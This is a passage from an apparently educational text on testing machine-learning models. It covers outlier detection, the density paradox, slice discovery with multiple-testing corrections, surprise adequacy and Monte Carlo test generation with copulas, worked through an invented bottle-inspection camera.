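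Density estimation estimates how densely the data is packed around each point. A kernel density estimate places a small bell curve on every data point and adds them up. A Gaussian mixture fits a few larger bell curves to the whole dataset. Both methods give the 250 mm bottle a low density.

A single density cut-off fails if normal inputs lie close together in one place and far apart in another. Dry, upright bottles look alike, but wet ones vary because droplets fall differently each time. A dry bottle with an odd reflection may be nearer to its neighbours than a typical wet bottle is to its own. The local outlier factor (LOF) would still flag the dry bottle, because it compares the density around a point with the density around that point's neighbours.

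Isolation forests find unusual inputs without computing distances. *Are generative deep models for novelty detection truly better?* (2018) describes how the algorithm repeatedly cuts the data at random and stores the cuts as a tree. The algorithm builds many such trees and averages the number of cuts needed to separate each point from the rest, which is lower for unusual points. For example, with blur values of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 4.4, a first cut at a random place between 0.5 and 4.4 isolates the 4.4 with a probability of 3.4/3.9, or 87%. Isolating the 0.8 always takes at least two cuts, one on each side.

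Clustering algorithms sort the data into groups of similar inputs. The tester then looks at points far from every group and at very small groups. The six photographs of one odd bottle would form one of these small groups.

Bouman and colleagues compared 32 methods on 52 real tabular datasets with labelled outliers. They ran each method with several settings and averaged the results, because a tester without labelled outliers cannot find the best setting. They scored the methods by AUC, which measures how well a method ranks outliers above normal rows. They called a dataset "global" if its outliers seemed to lie in sparse regions, and "local" if its outliers seemed to lie in regions that were sparse only compared with their surroundings.

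| Method | All datasets (AUC) | Global datasets | Local datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance to k neighbours | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Isolation forest | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Kernel density | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| LOF | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Isolation forests did well on global datasets and poorly on local ones, and LOF did the reverse. Testers seldom know which kind they have, so it makes sense to run both an isolation forest and a neighbour method such as LOF, and to inspect the inputs that either one flags. One clustering method averaged 0.52, barely better than guessing, when it weighted each score by cluster size, and 0.74 without the weights.

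Bouman and colleagues sorted the datasets into global and local by which methods did well on them, so the contrast between the two groups results partly from that sorting. Two datasets that earlier researchers had constructed to be local and global fell into the expected groups, which supports the distinction. A bigger problem is that "outlier" in these datasets often means a member of another class, whether or not it is rare. In a dataset on Parkinson's disease, for example, the outliers make up 75% of the rows.

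The ranking of methods may also depend on the choice of datasets. In *MacrOData*, Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026) concluded that the outliers in ADBench, a popular collection of 57 datasets, mostly resemble random noise added to every variable. Neighbour distances do well on that kind of outlier. Bouman and colleagues drew on ADBench and some of the same older collections, so this criticism probably applies to part of their comparison too. *MacrOData* provides 2,446 datasets as a replacement for ADBench. *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?* (2026) still counts isolation forests, neighbour distances and LOF among the competitive baselines for tabular data, so newer methods haven't made them obsolete.

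### Turning images and text into numbers

These methods need a list of numbers for each input. Pixel values are such a list, but distances between them say little about what an image shows. Suppose a crack darkens 200 pixels by 30 brightness levels each. The distance between the photographs with and without the crack is

√(200 × 30²) ≈ 424.

Brightening all 307,200 pixels of the intact photograph by just 2 levels, which nobody would notice, moves it by

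√(307,200 × 2²) ≈ 1,109,

more than two and a half times as far.

Testers pass each image through an encoder, a network trained on another task, which turns the image into a feature vector of a few hundred or thousand numbers. Images with similar content usually get similar vectors, even if their pixels differ.

What counts as unusual depends largely on the encoder. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) treated ImageNet as the familiar data and tried to detect images that came from four other collections. They used the same nearest-neighbour method with three encoders, all trained without labels. The average AUC was 0.67 with MAE, 0.87 with DINO and 0.93 with DINOv2. On iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, it was 0.48 with MAE, no better than guessing, and 0.99 with DINOv2. The detection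 method mattered much less, as the three they tried with DINOv2 averaged between 0.92 and 0.93.

A tester can represent a text as a simple feature vector of word counts, or use a language model to produce a vector that reflects its meaning. A complaint full of typing errors has unusual word counts but may have an ordinary meaning. A tester who wants to find both unusual wording and unusual meaning should run the analysis on each kind of vector.

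An encoder can also fail to capture the differences that matter most. One trained on everyday photographs may give nearly the same vector to an intact bottle and a cracked one. The tester can check for this by comparing the vectors of a few such pairs before she trusts a ranking of 40,000 photographs.

### Driving scenes that differ from the training data

Schmidt and colleagues used these tools to look for corner cases in driving. They count an image as a corner case if the probability of the image and its label under the training data is close to zero. An unfamiliar object makes one part of an image improbable, while fog or a different country changes the whole image. By this definition, developers can remove a corner case by adding similar images to the training data.

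One method for detecting changes to the whole image uses a network that labels each pixel by the kind of object it belongs to, trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes without bad weather. The method passes every training image through the network's encoder and averages each feature over the image, which gives one vector per image. It then scores new images in two ways, by their density under a Gaussian mixture fitted to those vectors and by their distance to the 50th-nearest training image.

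| New images | Gaussian mixture (AUC) | 50th neighbour (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC (fog, rain, snow and night) | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| A2D2 (a different driving dataset) | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Indian Driving Dataset | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Rainy Cityscapes | 0.991 | 0.989 |
| Foggy Cityscapes | 0.845 | 0.851 |

Four of the five scores are nearly perfect, but telling one collection from another is easier than finding a few unusual images within one. Collections can also differ in their cameras and locations, and those differences may help a detector as much as differences in weather do.

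Schmidt and colleagues compared three levels of fog. The AUC was 0.68 with the lightest fog and 0.985 with the heaviest. Light fog also did less damage to the network's segmentation score, which measures how well its labelled regions overlap with the true ones. The score was 58.8 in the lightest fog and 51.9 in the heaviest. The researchers argue that fog too light to detect is also less critical.

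That is reasonable as an average, but it is based on three levels of artificial fog, and an average over whole scenes can hide a missed pedestrian. The method could miss faint but harmful changes like the light haze in Koopman's example. The artificial fog was also harder to detect in a second set of street scenes, where the AUC was only 0.88 at the heaviest level.

Averaging over the image also makes small details hard to detect. The team pasted white boxes onto images to imitate a broken sensor, but they could not reliably detect boxes smaller than about 0.7% of the image and left them out of the analysis. In a bottle photograph, 0.7% is about 2,150 pixels, more than ten times the size of the 200-pixel crack. For the factory, this method would detect unusual lighting better than cracks, unless the tester divides each photograph into small patches and scores each patch.

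The encoder is also part of the network under test. If that network does not respond to some aspect of the scene, its feature vectors may omit that aspect, and an image unusual only in that respect will then look normal. An independent encoder avoids sharing this omission, though it may omit other aspects.

### When foreign data looks likely

Density estimates can fail badly on raw images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested Glow, a model that computes an exact density for any image. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it pictures of house numbers. They measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower value means a higher density. The CIFAR-10 test photographs averaged 3.46 and the house numbers 2.39, so the model assigned a much higher density to the unfamiliar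 pictures than to the kind it was trained on. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. Two other types of model had the same problem.

Part of the explanation is that in high dimensions the point of highest density is nothing like a typical sample. For example, if 3,072 independent variables each have a standard normal distribution, the density is highest where all of them are zero. The squared distance of a random draw from that point is a sum of 3,072 squares that average 1 each, so nearly every draw lies about √3,072 ≈ 55 away. An image at the peak would have a higher density than any real sample but resemble none of them. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review, notes that foreign data gets a high likelihood when it lies closer to the peak than the training data does, especially in directions in which the training data varies little. A photograph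 of a blank wall may be an example, since neighbouring pixels differ slightly in most photographs but hardly at all in this one. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that the effect is strongest when the training images are more complex than the foreign ones, which fits this explanation.

A tester could instead look for images whose density is unusually far from the average. But Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even an exact density is not enough, because it depends on how the data is represented. Suppose brightness x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so every value has the same density. If the camera stores the square root of x instead, the density of a stored value y is 2y, so images stored at 0.9 have nine times the density of images stored at 0.1. The dark images now look unusual, even though the photographs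 are the same and no information has been lost. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can give every point the same density, or rank the points by density in any order. They conclude that anyone looking for outliers has to state what should count as unusual.

Their proof covers any coordinates, including absurd ones, so it doesn't make density useless for sensibly chosen variables. But it does mean that better density models alone won't make density a reliable way to detect unusual inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) fitted a Gaussian mixture closely to the training data, then steadily worsened the fit, and found that detection of foreign images improved throughout. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues found that a recent diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels still assigned higher likelihood to images of house numbers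 than to CIFAR-10 images, but that the same type of model separated the two sets much better when it used feature vectors.

Researchers are still proposing ways to fix density estimates made from pixels. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) uses a model that converts each image into random noise, then tests the noise for patterns that genuine noise would lack. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) disturbs images more strongly the less they resemble stored training images, which lowers the likelihood the model assigns to unfamiliar images. For the bottle camera, it is safer to estimate densities from the four measured factors or from feature vectors, and to compare the ranking with one based on neighbour distances.

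### Telling rare inputs from mistakes

An input may rank as highly unusual because of a recording error. Sonntag and colleagues divided motorway recordings into about 100,000 short driving scenarios and ranked them by distance to their tenth-nearest neighbour. Two of the highest-ranked scenarios were errors in the data. In one, a vehicle appeared to drive backwards at high speed, and in the other, a single vehicle appeared as two overlapping ones. The highest-ranked scenarios also included real events, such as a truck that started to exit the motorway and then drove slowly back onto it from the exit lane.

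No score separates errors from genuine rare inputs, so someone has to examine them. Suppose the bottle dataset contains 14 bright images whose light readings indicate a dark hall. The tester looks at the original photographs as well as the table of measurements. She compares the light readings with those from a second sensor, and with readings from the minutes before and after, because a stuck sensor repeats one value. An inspector who hasn't seen the existing labels judges each bottle again. They find that dust had covered the light sensor in nine cases, so the hall was not dark. In the other five, a new steel guard had reflected light onto the bottle. The tester corrects the nine records and keeps the five photographs as genuine rare inputs. If she had deleted all 14 as errors, she would have lost the only examples of the reflection.

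She should also mix in some randomly chosen photographs without telling the inspector which are which. Sonntag and colleagues did this with 21 developers of automated vehicles, who watched 15 high-ranked scenarios, with the data errors removed, and 10 random ones. The developers rated the random scenarios as mostly normal. Their ratings of the high-ranked ones were spread fairly evenly from normal to very unusual, so the ranking helped but also picked out many scenarios that experts found unremarkable. About 80% of the developers said that the 25 scenarios included at least one edge case, which is an easy standard to meet. About half of them named the same one, a car that crosses several lanes and stops on the emergency lane.

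Checking the top of the list misses errors that look ordinary. If the dust had lowered the light readings only slightly, those nine photographs would have stayed in the middle of the data.

### Inputs missing from the data and the results for later tests

Statistical analysis scores only the inputs in the dataset, so it misses any that nobody collected. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that some data is too expensive or too dangerous to collect, so the missing inputs are often the risky ones.

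Comparing the dataset with the written operating conditions reveals gaps in the listed factors, such as a lack of photographs taken in light between 300 and 390 lux. Finding gaps in combinations of factors requires a separate count. The comparison doesn't reveal factors that nobody listed, such as the new supplier's green glass, which the tester is more likely to learn about from the purchasing department than from the photographs.

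The analysis gives the tester a list of factors, the range and typical values of each, the correlations between them, and a list of regions to test.

| Suspect region (invented) | What the dataset contains |
|---|---|
| Light from 300 to 390 lux | No photographs |
| Blur above 4.4 pixels | No photographs; about one bottle in 312,500 may exceed 6 pixels |
| Tilt above 9 degrees with wetness above 24% | 3 photographs |
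| Embossed logo | 12 photographs |
| Light reflected from the steel guard | 5 photographs |

The correlations matter when she generates new cases. If she drew hall light and image brightness independently from normal distributions, about one case in 224 would combine a hall light of −1.5 or lower with an image brightness of 1.5 or higher. With a correlation of 0.9, that combination would practically never occur. Independent draws would therefore use tests on cases that only the steel guard can produce.

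## How are groups of inputs found on which a particular model fails?

The tester listed suspect regions by statistically analyzing the invented bottle dataset, but the list would be the same for any model trained on those photographs. To learn where this particular model fails, she has to run it and look at its errors. She can also look at its activations, the numbers that the units inside a neural network compute while processing an input.

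A single error is hard to act on, so testers look for slices, which are groups of inputs that share a describable property and on which the model does worse than on other inputs. Oakden-Rayner found the missed collapsed lungs by reviewing a model's mistakes herself. Several methods now automate part of that work.

### Searching the recorded factors

If the dataset includes properties of each input, a program can try combinations of them to find groups on which the model does badly. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes such a program, Slice Finder. In one example, a model predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The model's average loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives the right answer a lower probability, was 0.35 over 30,000 people but 0.56 for the 400 with doctorates.

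Slice Finder compares each slice with the rest of the data. A t-test checks whether chance could explain the higher average loss L, and an effect size measures how large the difference is compared with the variances σ² of the individual losses:

φ = √2 × (L_slice − L_rest)/√(σ²_slice + σ²_rest).

The program keeps slices that pass both checks. It lists those with the fewest conditions first, because a slice such as "wet bottles" is more useful to a tester than one defined by five conditions. Among slices with the same number of conditions, it lists the largest first.

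For the invented camera, which made 50 errors on 10,000 held-out photographs, a search might turn up these slices:

| Slice (invented) | Photographs | Errors | Error rate | Errors above the 0.5% average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wetness above 24% | 100 | 9 | 9% | 8.5 |
| Tilt above 9 degrees | 100 | 3 | 3% | 2.5 |
| Embossed logo | 3 | 2 | 67% | 2.0 |

The logo has the highest error rate, based on three photographs. Wet bottles have the most excess errors, shown in the last column, so fixing those would improve the overall score most. The tester should look at both rankings, since errors in a rare slice can still be the most serious.

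Effect size can understate how much worse a model does on a slice when errors are rare. If each error counts as a loss of 1 and each right answer as 0, the wet slice has an effect size of 0.41. By the usual rule of thumb, this is between small (0.2) and medium (0.5), although the slice's error rate is more than 20 times that of the other bottles.

### False alarms from searching many slices

Four factors with five intervals each give 20 slices with one condition, 150 with two, 500 with three and 625 with four, or 1,295 in all. Suppose the tester checks 1,000 slices at a significance level of 5%, which means that each check has a 5% chance of flagging a slice that is no worse than the rest. If the camera is no worse on any of them, she can expect

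1,000 × 0.05 = 50

false alarms. Chung and colleagues point out that even eight independent tests have a 34% chance of producing at least one. Overlap between slices doesn't change the average of 50, but it makes the false alarms arrive in batches. A few unlucky errors on wet bottles will also raise the error rates of "wet and dim" and "wet and tilted".

Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 slices really are worse and the test flags 8 of them. It also flags about 50 of the other 990 by mistake, so about 86% of the flagged slices are false alarms.

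One remedy is a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, giving 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%. If the true error rate on wet bottles were 0.5%, the probability of nine or more errors in 100 photographs would be about 2 in a billion, far below the threshold. The probability for the tilt slice, 0.014, is well above the threshold, and the probability for the logo slice, 0.000075, is slightly above it. The logo result doesn't show that the camera copes with logos, because a slice of three photographs can hardly meet such a strict threshold.

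A less strict correction than Bonferroni limits the false discovery rate, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes as the expected proportion of false positives among the reported discoveries. Slice Finder controls a version of this rate. The less strict correction usually suits testing better, because missing a slice and leaving it in the product is worse than spending some time on a false alarm.

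The other remedy is to test the 58 flagged slices again on new photographs. At the 5% level, only two or three of the false alarms should survive, along with about six of the real ones. The new photographs also give a fairer estimate of the error rate on each slice. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* warns that effects selected as discoveries tend to be overestimated, even after a correction for multiple tests, because they were selected partly by luck. The true error rate on wet bottles may well be below 9%.

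Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025), in *SubROC*, combine both remedies. In their experiments they split each dataset into four equal parts: one to train the model, one to search for subgroups on which it performs badly, one to test whether its performance on those subgroups is significantly worse, and one to evaluate the results. To test significance, they compare each subgroup with 1,000 random groups of the same size and class balance, then correct for the number of subgroups tested.

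Splitting works badly for the logo slice because it has only three photographs, so the tester would do better to order 30 bottles with logos. She must not look through all 1,000 results, pick the worst three slices and correct for only three tests on the same data. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for comparing a model's performance across subgroups, treats choosing subgroups after seeing the results as malpractice.

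### Groups that nobody recorded

Slice Finder can't find a slice defined by a property that nobody recorded, such as the chest drains in the X-rays. Slice discovery methods look for such groups in the images themselves. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method of the same name that does this in three steps.

It first turns every image into a feature vector with an encoder such as CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. CLIP produces similar vectors for an image and a text that describes it.

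Next it sorts the images into groups with a Gaussian mixture that also takes the labels and the model's answers into account. An image's fit to group j is

P(j) × P(vector | j) × P(label | j)^γ × P(answer | j)^γ.

The exponent γ controls how much errors affect the grouping. Suppose the camera answered "cracked" for an intact bottle with a logo, and the bottle's vector and label fit two groups of equal size equally well. In group A, 90% of the answers are "cracked", and in group B 5% are. With γ = 0 the answer is ignored, and the bottle belongs to each group with a probability of 50%. With γ = 1 the probability for group A is 0.90/(0.90 + 0.05), or about 95%. A very large γ would sort the images by type of error alone, and the images within a group would no longer share any visible feature.

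Finally, Domino describes each group in words. It averages the vectors in the group, subtracts the average vector of the group's most common class and picks the phrase whose vector best matches the difference. The subtraction removes what all intact bottles share, so Domino can pick "logo" instead of "bottle".

The tester can then rank the groups by excess error as before. However, because the sorting used the model's errors, some groups will have a high error rate by construction. She therefore needs to describe a group without mentioning the model's answer, for example as "bottles with an embossed logo", and measure the error rate on new bottles that fit the description.

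Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each had at least one known slice on which the model did worse because a subclass was rare, a misleading feature was correlated with the label or many labels were wrong. Domino identified 36% of these slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, Domino's top-ranked phrase was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

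Domino missed nearly two thirds of the slices that were known to exist, and its developers warn that such tools could give a false sense of security. On slices caused by a misleading correlation, Domino's mixture model did worse than the much simpler method of grouping images by true label and model prediction, which puts all false alarms in one group and all missed cases in another. This simpler method is worth trying first because it takes only minutes.

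Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue in *CB-SLICE* that a description from an outside encoder may not match the reason the model failed. Their method needs a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts that people can name, such as a bird's size, and then computes its answer from those predictions alone. CB-SLICE finds the concepts that most affect the answers on misclassified images, groups only those images by their predicted concepts, and names the concepts that best characterise each group. It ranks a group highly if its members have the same wrong answer and resemble one another, and it penalises very small groups.

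The researchers compared the methods on datasets with known problem groups. Waterbirds, for example, contains pictures of land birds and water birds, usually against matching backgrounds, so the problem groups are land birds on water and water birds on land. "Precision at 10" is the share of the ten most typical members of a discovered group that belong to the known group. "Purity" here is the same share for the whole discovered group.

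| Dataset | Domino: precision at 10 | CB-SLICE: precision at 10 | Domino: purity | CB-SLICE: purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

CB-SLICE had two advantages in this comparison. The concepts for Waterbirds included the background, so the method already had a label for the feature that defined the problem groups. It also sorted only errors, and the problem groups make up a larger share of the errors than of all images. The comparison therefore shows how well the method works when someone has already listed the right concepts, which is the hard part in a factory.

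Its explanations can still correct a wrong diagnosis. In one group of land birds that the model mistook for water birds, the main cause was a wrong prediction of "medium size", because about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds. The model correctly classified about 80% of all land birds on water, so the background alone did not explain the failures.

When a model locates objects in a scene, its failures may depend on how the objects are arranged. Zhang et al. (2025), in *GH-ESD*, generate hypotheses about what causes such errors and test them statistically.

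### How surprising an input is to the model

Slice discovery needs labelled errors, but surprise adequacy can score a new input before anyone has checked the model's answer. It measures how far the model's activations on that input lie from its activations on the training data. This resembles the nearest-neighbour methods for datasets, but uses the activations of the model under test and takes the classes into account.

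Suppose the camera classifies a new bottle as intact. The intact training bottle with the most similar activations is at a distance of 4 from the new bottle. The nearest cracked training bottle is at a distance of 8 from that intact training bottle. The surprise is 4/8 = 0.5, and a higher ratio means a more surprising input.

*Corner case data description and detection* adapts this ratio to find inputs that the model gets wrong. It measures the second distance from the new bottle itself. If the nearest cracked bottle is only 5 away, the ratio rises to 4/5 = 0.8, which better reflects that the new bottle lies near the boundary between the classes. The paper also replaces each single neighbour with the average of a small neighbourhood, for example 20 training inputs, so that one odd training photograph that resembles the new photograph does not make the new photograph look ordinary.

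On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, these changes raised the AUC for detecting errors from 0.976 to 0.997, using the network's final layer. On photographs of metal castings from industrial quality inspection, a task much like the bottle camera's, they raised it from 0.799 to 0.991. The second result is less certain than it looks because the model classified 97.9% of the 715 test castings correctly, which left only about 15 errors to detect. The paper also defines the ratio by the class an input "belongs to", which could mean its true class or the class the model predicts. For unlabelled inputs, it has to be the predicted class. If the experiments used the true class, the score would already include some information about the error it was meant to predict.

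### Stepping towards a boundary

A tester can also start from an input the model handles well and modify it until the model's answer changes. Zhu and Bayley define a boundary by pairs of inputs that are within a chosen distance of each other and receive different answers. They call their approach exploratory because each answer determines which input to try next.

Repeatedly halving the interval is a simple way to do this. Say the camera classifies an intact bottle as "intact" when it is dry and "cracked" when droplets cover 40% of the glass. The tester tries 20%. If the result is "intact", the boundary lies between 20% and 40%, and she tries 30%. Seven trials narrow it down to about 0.3 percentage points, whereas a sweep in steps of 0.3 points would take more than 100. Since water doesn't crack a bottle, the right answer is "intact" throughout, and any boundary within the operating conditions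 is a failure.

Halving finds only one boundary. If the camera also fails between 8% and 10% wetness but works again above 10%, the search above would miss that failure. The search also can't start if both ends of the range have the same result.

Zhu and Bayley automated three search strategies and tried them on 10 hand-coded classifiers and 48 trained models. They report that the strategies found boundaries between classes with reasonable effort. All of these classifiers took a list of named features as input. For a model that takes camera images, the tester has to search over factors such as wetness rather than over pixels.

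### Answers that flip under blur

A trained model often gets nearly all its training examples right, including the unusual ones, so its training errors reveal little. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, proposes blurring every training image in the same way and flagging those for which the model's answer changes. Kumar's reasoning is that the model handles most images with a shared rule, such as "water in the background means water bird", and has to memorise the exceptions one by one. Kumar expects blurring to change the memorised answers more often.

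On Waterbirds, the blur spread over roughly a tenth of the image width and gave these results:

| Training images | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Land birds on land | 3,498 | 7.3% |
| Land birds on water | 184 | 70.7% |
| Water birds on land | 56 | 69.6% |
| Water birds on water | 1,057 | 3.5% |

The method flagged 462 images, including 169 of the 240 exceptions. Its recall was 70.4% and its precision was 36.6%, compared with a precision of 5% for random selection. Kumar then retrained the model with the flagged images weighted more heavily. Accuracy on the worst of the four groups rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, close to the 85.8% achieved with the true group labels.

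This result comes from one dataset and one training run, and Kumar did not try other strengths of blur. Another possible explanation is that strong blur removes the details of the bird but leaves the colours of the background, so the model relies on the background and changes its answer for exactly the birds on the wrong background. If so, the method depends on the misleading feature surviving the blur. Blur might erase a chest drain, which is a thin line, and the flagged X-rays could then be the ordinary ones with drains.

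### Confident errors and small groups

The inputs on which a model is least certain are a poor place to look for failures when the model has learned a misleading correlation, because its confidence then depends on the same correlation.

Suppose workers photographed most of the cracked bottles on an inspection bench and most of the intact ones on the belt. The model adds 2 to a score z if it detects a crack and subtracts 2 if it doesn't. It also adds 6 for the bench and subtracts 6 for the belt. It then gives "cracked" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

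| Bottle (invented) | Score z | Probability of "cracked" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked, on the bench | 8 | 99.97% | Right |
| Intact, on the belt | −8 | 0.03% | Right |
| Cracked, on the belt | −4 | 1.8% | Wrong |
| Intact, on the bench | 4 | 98.2% | Wrong |

The model is more than 98% confident in both wrong answers. If the factory sends an inspector only the bottles on which the model is less than 90% confident, the inspector will not see these errors.

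*Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect with a simple classifier that has two input features, only one of which determines the right answer. When the features are correlated in the training data, the learned boundary tilts. The classifier is then wrong in large regions far from that boundary, and a tester who picks inputs close to it never tests those regions.

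Their remedy is to average the uncertainty over each source of data, such as a camera or a region, and to pick new inputs from the sources with the highest averages. This may help because, in the invented scores, the model is slightly less confident when it is wrong (98.2%) than when it is right (99.97%), and such a small difference is easier to see in an average over many photographs than in a single one. The method works only if some sources break the correlation more often than others.

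Surprise adequacy may have the same weakness as confidence. If the activations mostly reflect the background, a cracked bottle on the belt will produce activations similar to those of intact bottles on the belt, so its surprise will be low.

Labels for the affected groups would solve much of this, but they are often missing. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested SpRAy, a method for creating them automatically. SpRAy produces a heatmap for each image, showing which parts contributed to the model's answer, and then groups similar heatmaps. Ideally, images the model classified by the background end up in one group and images it classified by the object in another. In these tests, SpRAy performed poorly when the features were complex or the minority group was very small.

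They also kept the misleading correlation in the validation data, the labelled examples that developers use to choose between models and settings. This is realistic, but it left very few minority examples for validation, which the study found made these choices unreliable.

Accuracy on only a few examples is an unreliable way to compare models. Suppose one model is right on 80% of cracked bottles on the belt and another on 60%, and the validation data contains five such bottles. If the errors are independent, the worse model gets at least as many of the five right as the better one 36% of the time.

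## How does Monte Carlo simulation generate test cases?

Monte Carlo test generation creates new cases, whereas outlier rankings and slice searches can only find cases among photographs that someone has already taken. The tester draws the conditions for each case at random from the input profile, runs the model on thousands of cases and counts the failures. Every condition comes up about as often as it should in use, so the share of cases that fail is an estimate of the failure rate in use.

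Monte Carlo methods use random sampling to estimate quantities that are too hard to calculate. In *Model validation*, from the podcast The AI Fundamentalists, co-host Andrew Clark traces them to physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme of the 1940s. A camera's failure rate is also too hard to calculate, because no formula relates its model's millions of weights to the bottles on a production line.

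### Factors and their distributions

In the invented bottle example, the factory has retrained the camera's model on more photographs of wet, tilted and embossed bottles, and the tester wants to know its failure rate. She first chooses the factors: light, blur, tilt, wetness and glare from the steel guard. The training data has only five photographs with glare because the factory installed the guard shortly before data collection ended. An engineer who watched the line for a day estimates that glare now affects 1% of the bottles.

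She also has to decide what share of the bottles should be cracked, since a model may do better on one class than the other. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a model that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on one of 100 cats and 900 dogs. With four cats for every three dogs, roughly the ratio in Germany, the accuracy is 90.7%.

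Software engineers call the input profile an operational profile. According to *Software Safety Demonstration and Idemnification* (2015), Musa, a pioneer of software reliability, defined it as a program's set of "run types" and the probability of each.

Next, the tester fits a distribution to each factor. A normal distribution with a mean of 780 lux and a standard deviation of 100 lux matches the recorded light levels well. For blur, she uses the recorded values up to 2 pixels and the fitted tail curve above that. She can draw tilt and wetness directly from the recorded values. Before she does, someone has to measure the tilt by hand in the 320 photographs where the software missed it, because these show some of the wettest bottles.

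### Drawing related factors together

Suppose the camera lengthens its exposure when the hall is dim, so moving bottles blur more. If the tester sampled light and blur independently, she would get too few images that are both dark and blurred. She can avoid this with a copula, which describes how factors depend on one another separately from each factor's own distribution.

To see what a copula is, replace every value by its percentile. A light level of 580 lux becomes 2.3%, because 2.3% of the photographs are darker. Percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 100% whatever the original units, so the only information left is which percentiles of light tend to occur with which percentiles of blur. The copula is the joint distribution of these percentiles. As *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) explains, the name refers to the way it couples a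 joint distribution to the distributions of the single variables. Sklar's theorem guarantees that every joint distribution can take this form:

F(x₁, …, x_d) = C(F₁(x₁), …, F_d(x_d)).

Here F is the probability that every factor is at or below its given value, F₁ to F_d are the corresponding probabilities for each factor alone, and C is the copula.

The Gaussian copula takes its pattern of dependence from the normal distribution. Suppose its correlation for light and blur is −0.6. The tester draws two independent numbers from a standard normal distribution, say −2 and 2. She uses −2 as the score for light and calculates the score for blur as

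−0.6 × (−2) + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8,

where the factor 0.8 = √(1 − 0.6²) keeps the variance at 1. A score of −2 is at the 2.3rd percentile and a score of 2.8 at the 99.74th. Looking up these percentiles in the two fitted distributions gives 580 lux and 2.3 pixels of blur. With this copula, about 19 bottles in 10,000 are in both the dimmest 1% and the blurriest 1%. With independent draws, only one would be.

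A single correlation cannot describe every relationship between variables. In *Estimating the Joint Probability of Scenario Parameters with Gaussian Mixture Copula Models*, Reichenbächer, Rank and colleagues (2025) used about 18 million recorded traffic situations to compare three models of how speeds, distances and braking vary together. They compared each model's samples with the real data using the Sinkhorn distance, which is roughly how far the points in one set must move to match the other.

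| Model | Emergency braking: distance | Sudden deceleration: distance |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian copula | 0.511 | 11.8 |
| Gaussian mixture copula | 0.436 | 1.69 |
| Gaussian mixture, no copula | 0.542 | 1.65 |

The Gaussian copula was adequate for one kind of situation and very poor for the other, so a tester should compare generated cases with real ones before relying on the copula. The recordings came from Mercedes-Benz customers' cars, which send a report only when an assistance system detects a critical situation, so the fitted models describe critical situations rather than ordinary driving.

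Wiesbrock, who models railway lines for automatic trains, asks engineers for the distribution of each factor and a simple function for each dependency. An algorithm then calculates all the conditional probabilities. This method suits projects with more expert knowledge than data. A tester with plenty of data could instead reuse whole rows from the factory log, which preserves every dependency but never produces a new combination.

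### From a row of numbers to a result

A draw is a row of values, such as 580 lux, 2.3 pixels of blur, 3 degrees of tilt, 10% wetness, a crack and no glare. The tester can turn it into an image with a simulator that renders a bottle from a three-dimensional model, or with software that alters an existing photograph. RichardWebster and Veenhuis (2026), in *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, demonstrate a toolkit that alters sample images to imitate real conditions. They recommend using it to complement field data, which they consider the gold standard.

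Software can easily darken or blur a photograph, but it can't reliably restore detail that blur has removed or show a side of the bottle that the camera never saw. The tester therefore starts from sharp photographs of dry bottles and uses a simulator for tilt.

She runs the model on the image and records the result, including the probability the model gave to each answer, next to the conditions that produced it. Then she draws the next case.

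### Twelve errors in 10,000 images

Suppose the camera makes 12 errors on 10,000 generated images. The estimated failure rate is

12/10,000 = 0.0012 = 0.12%,

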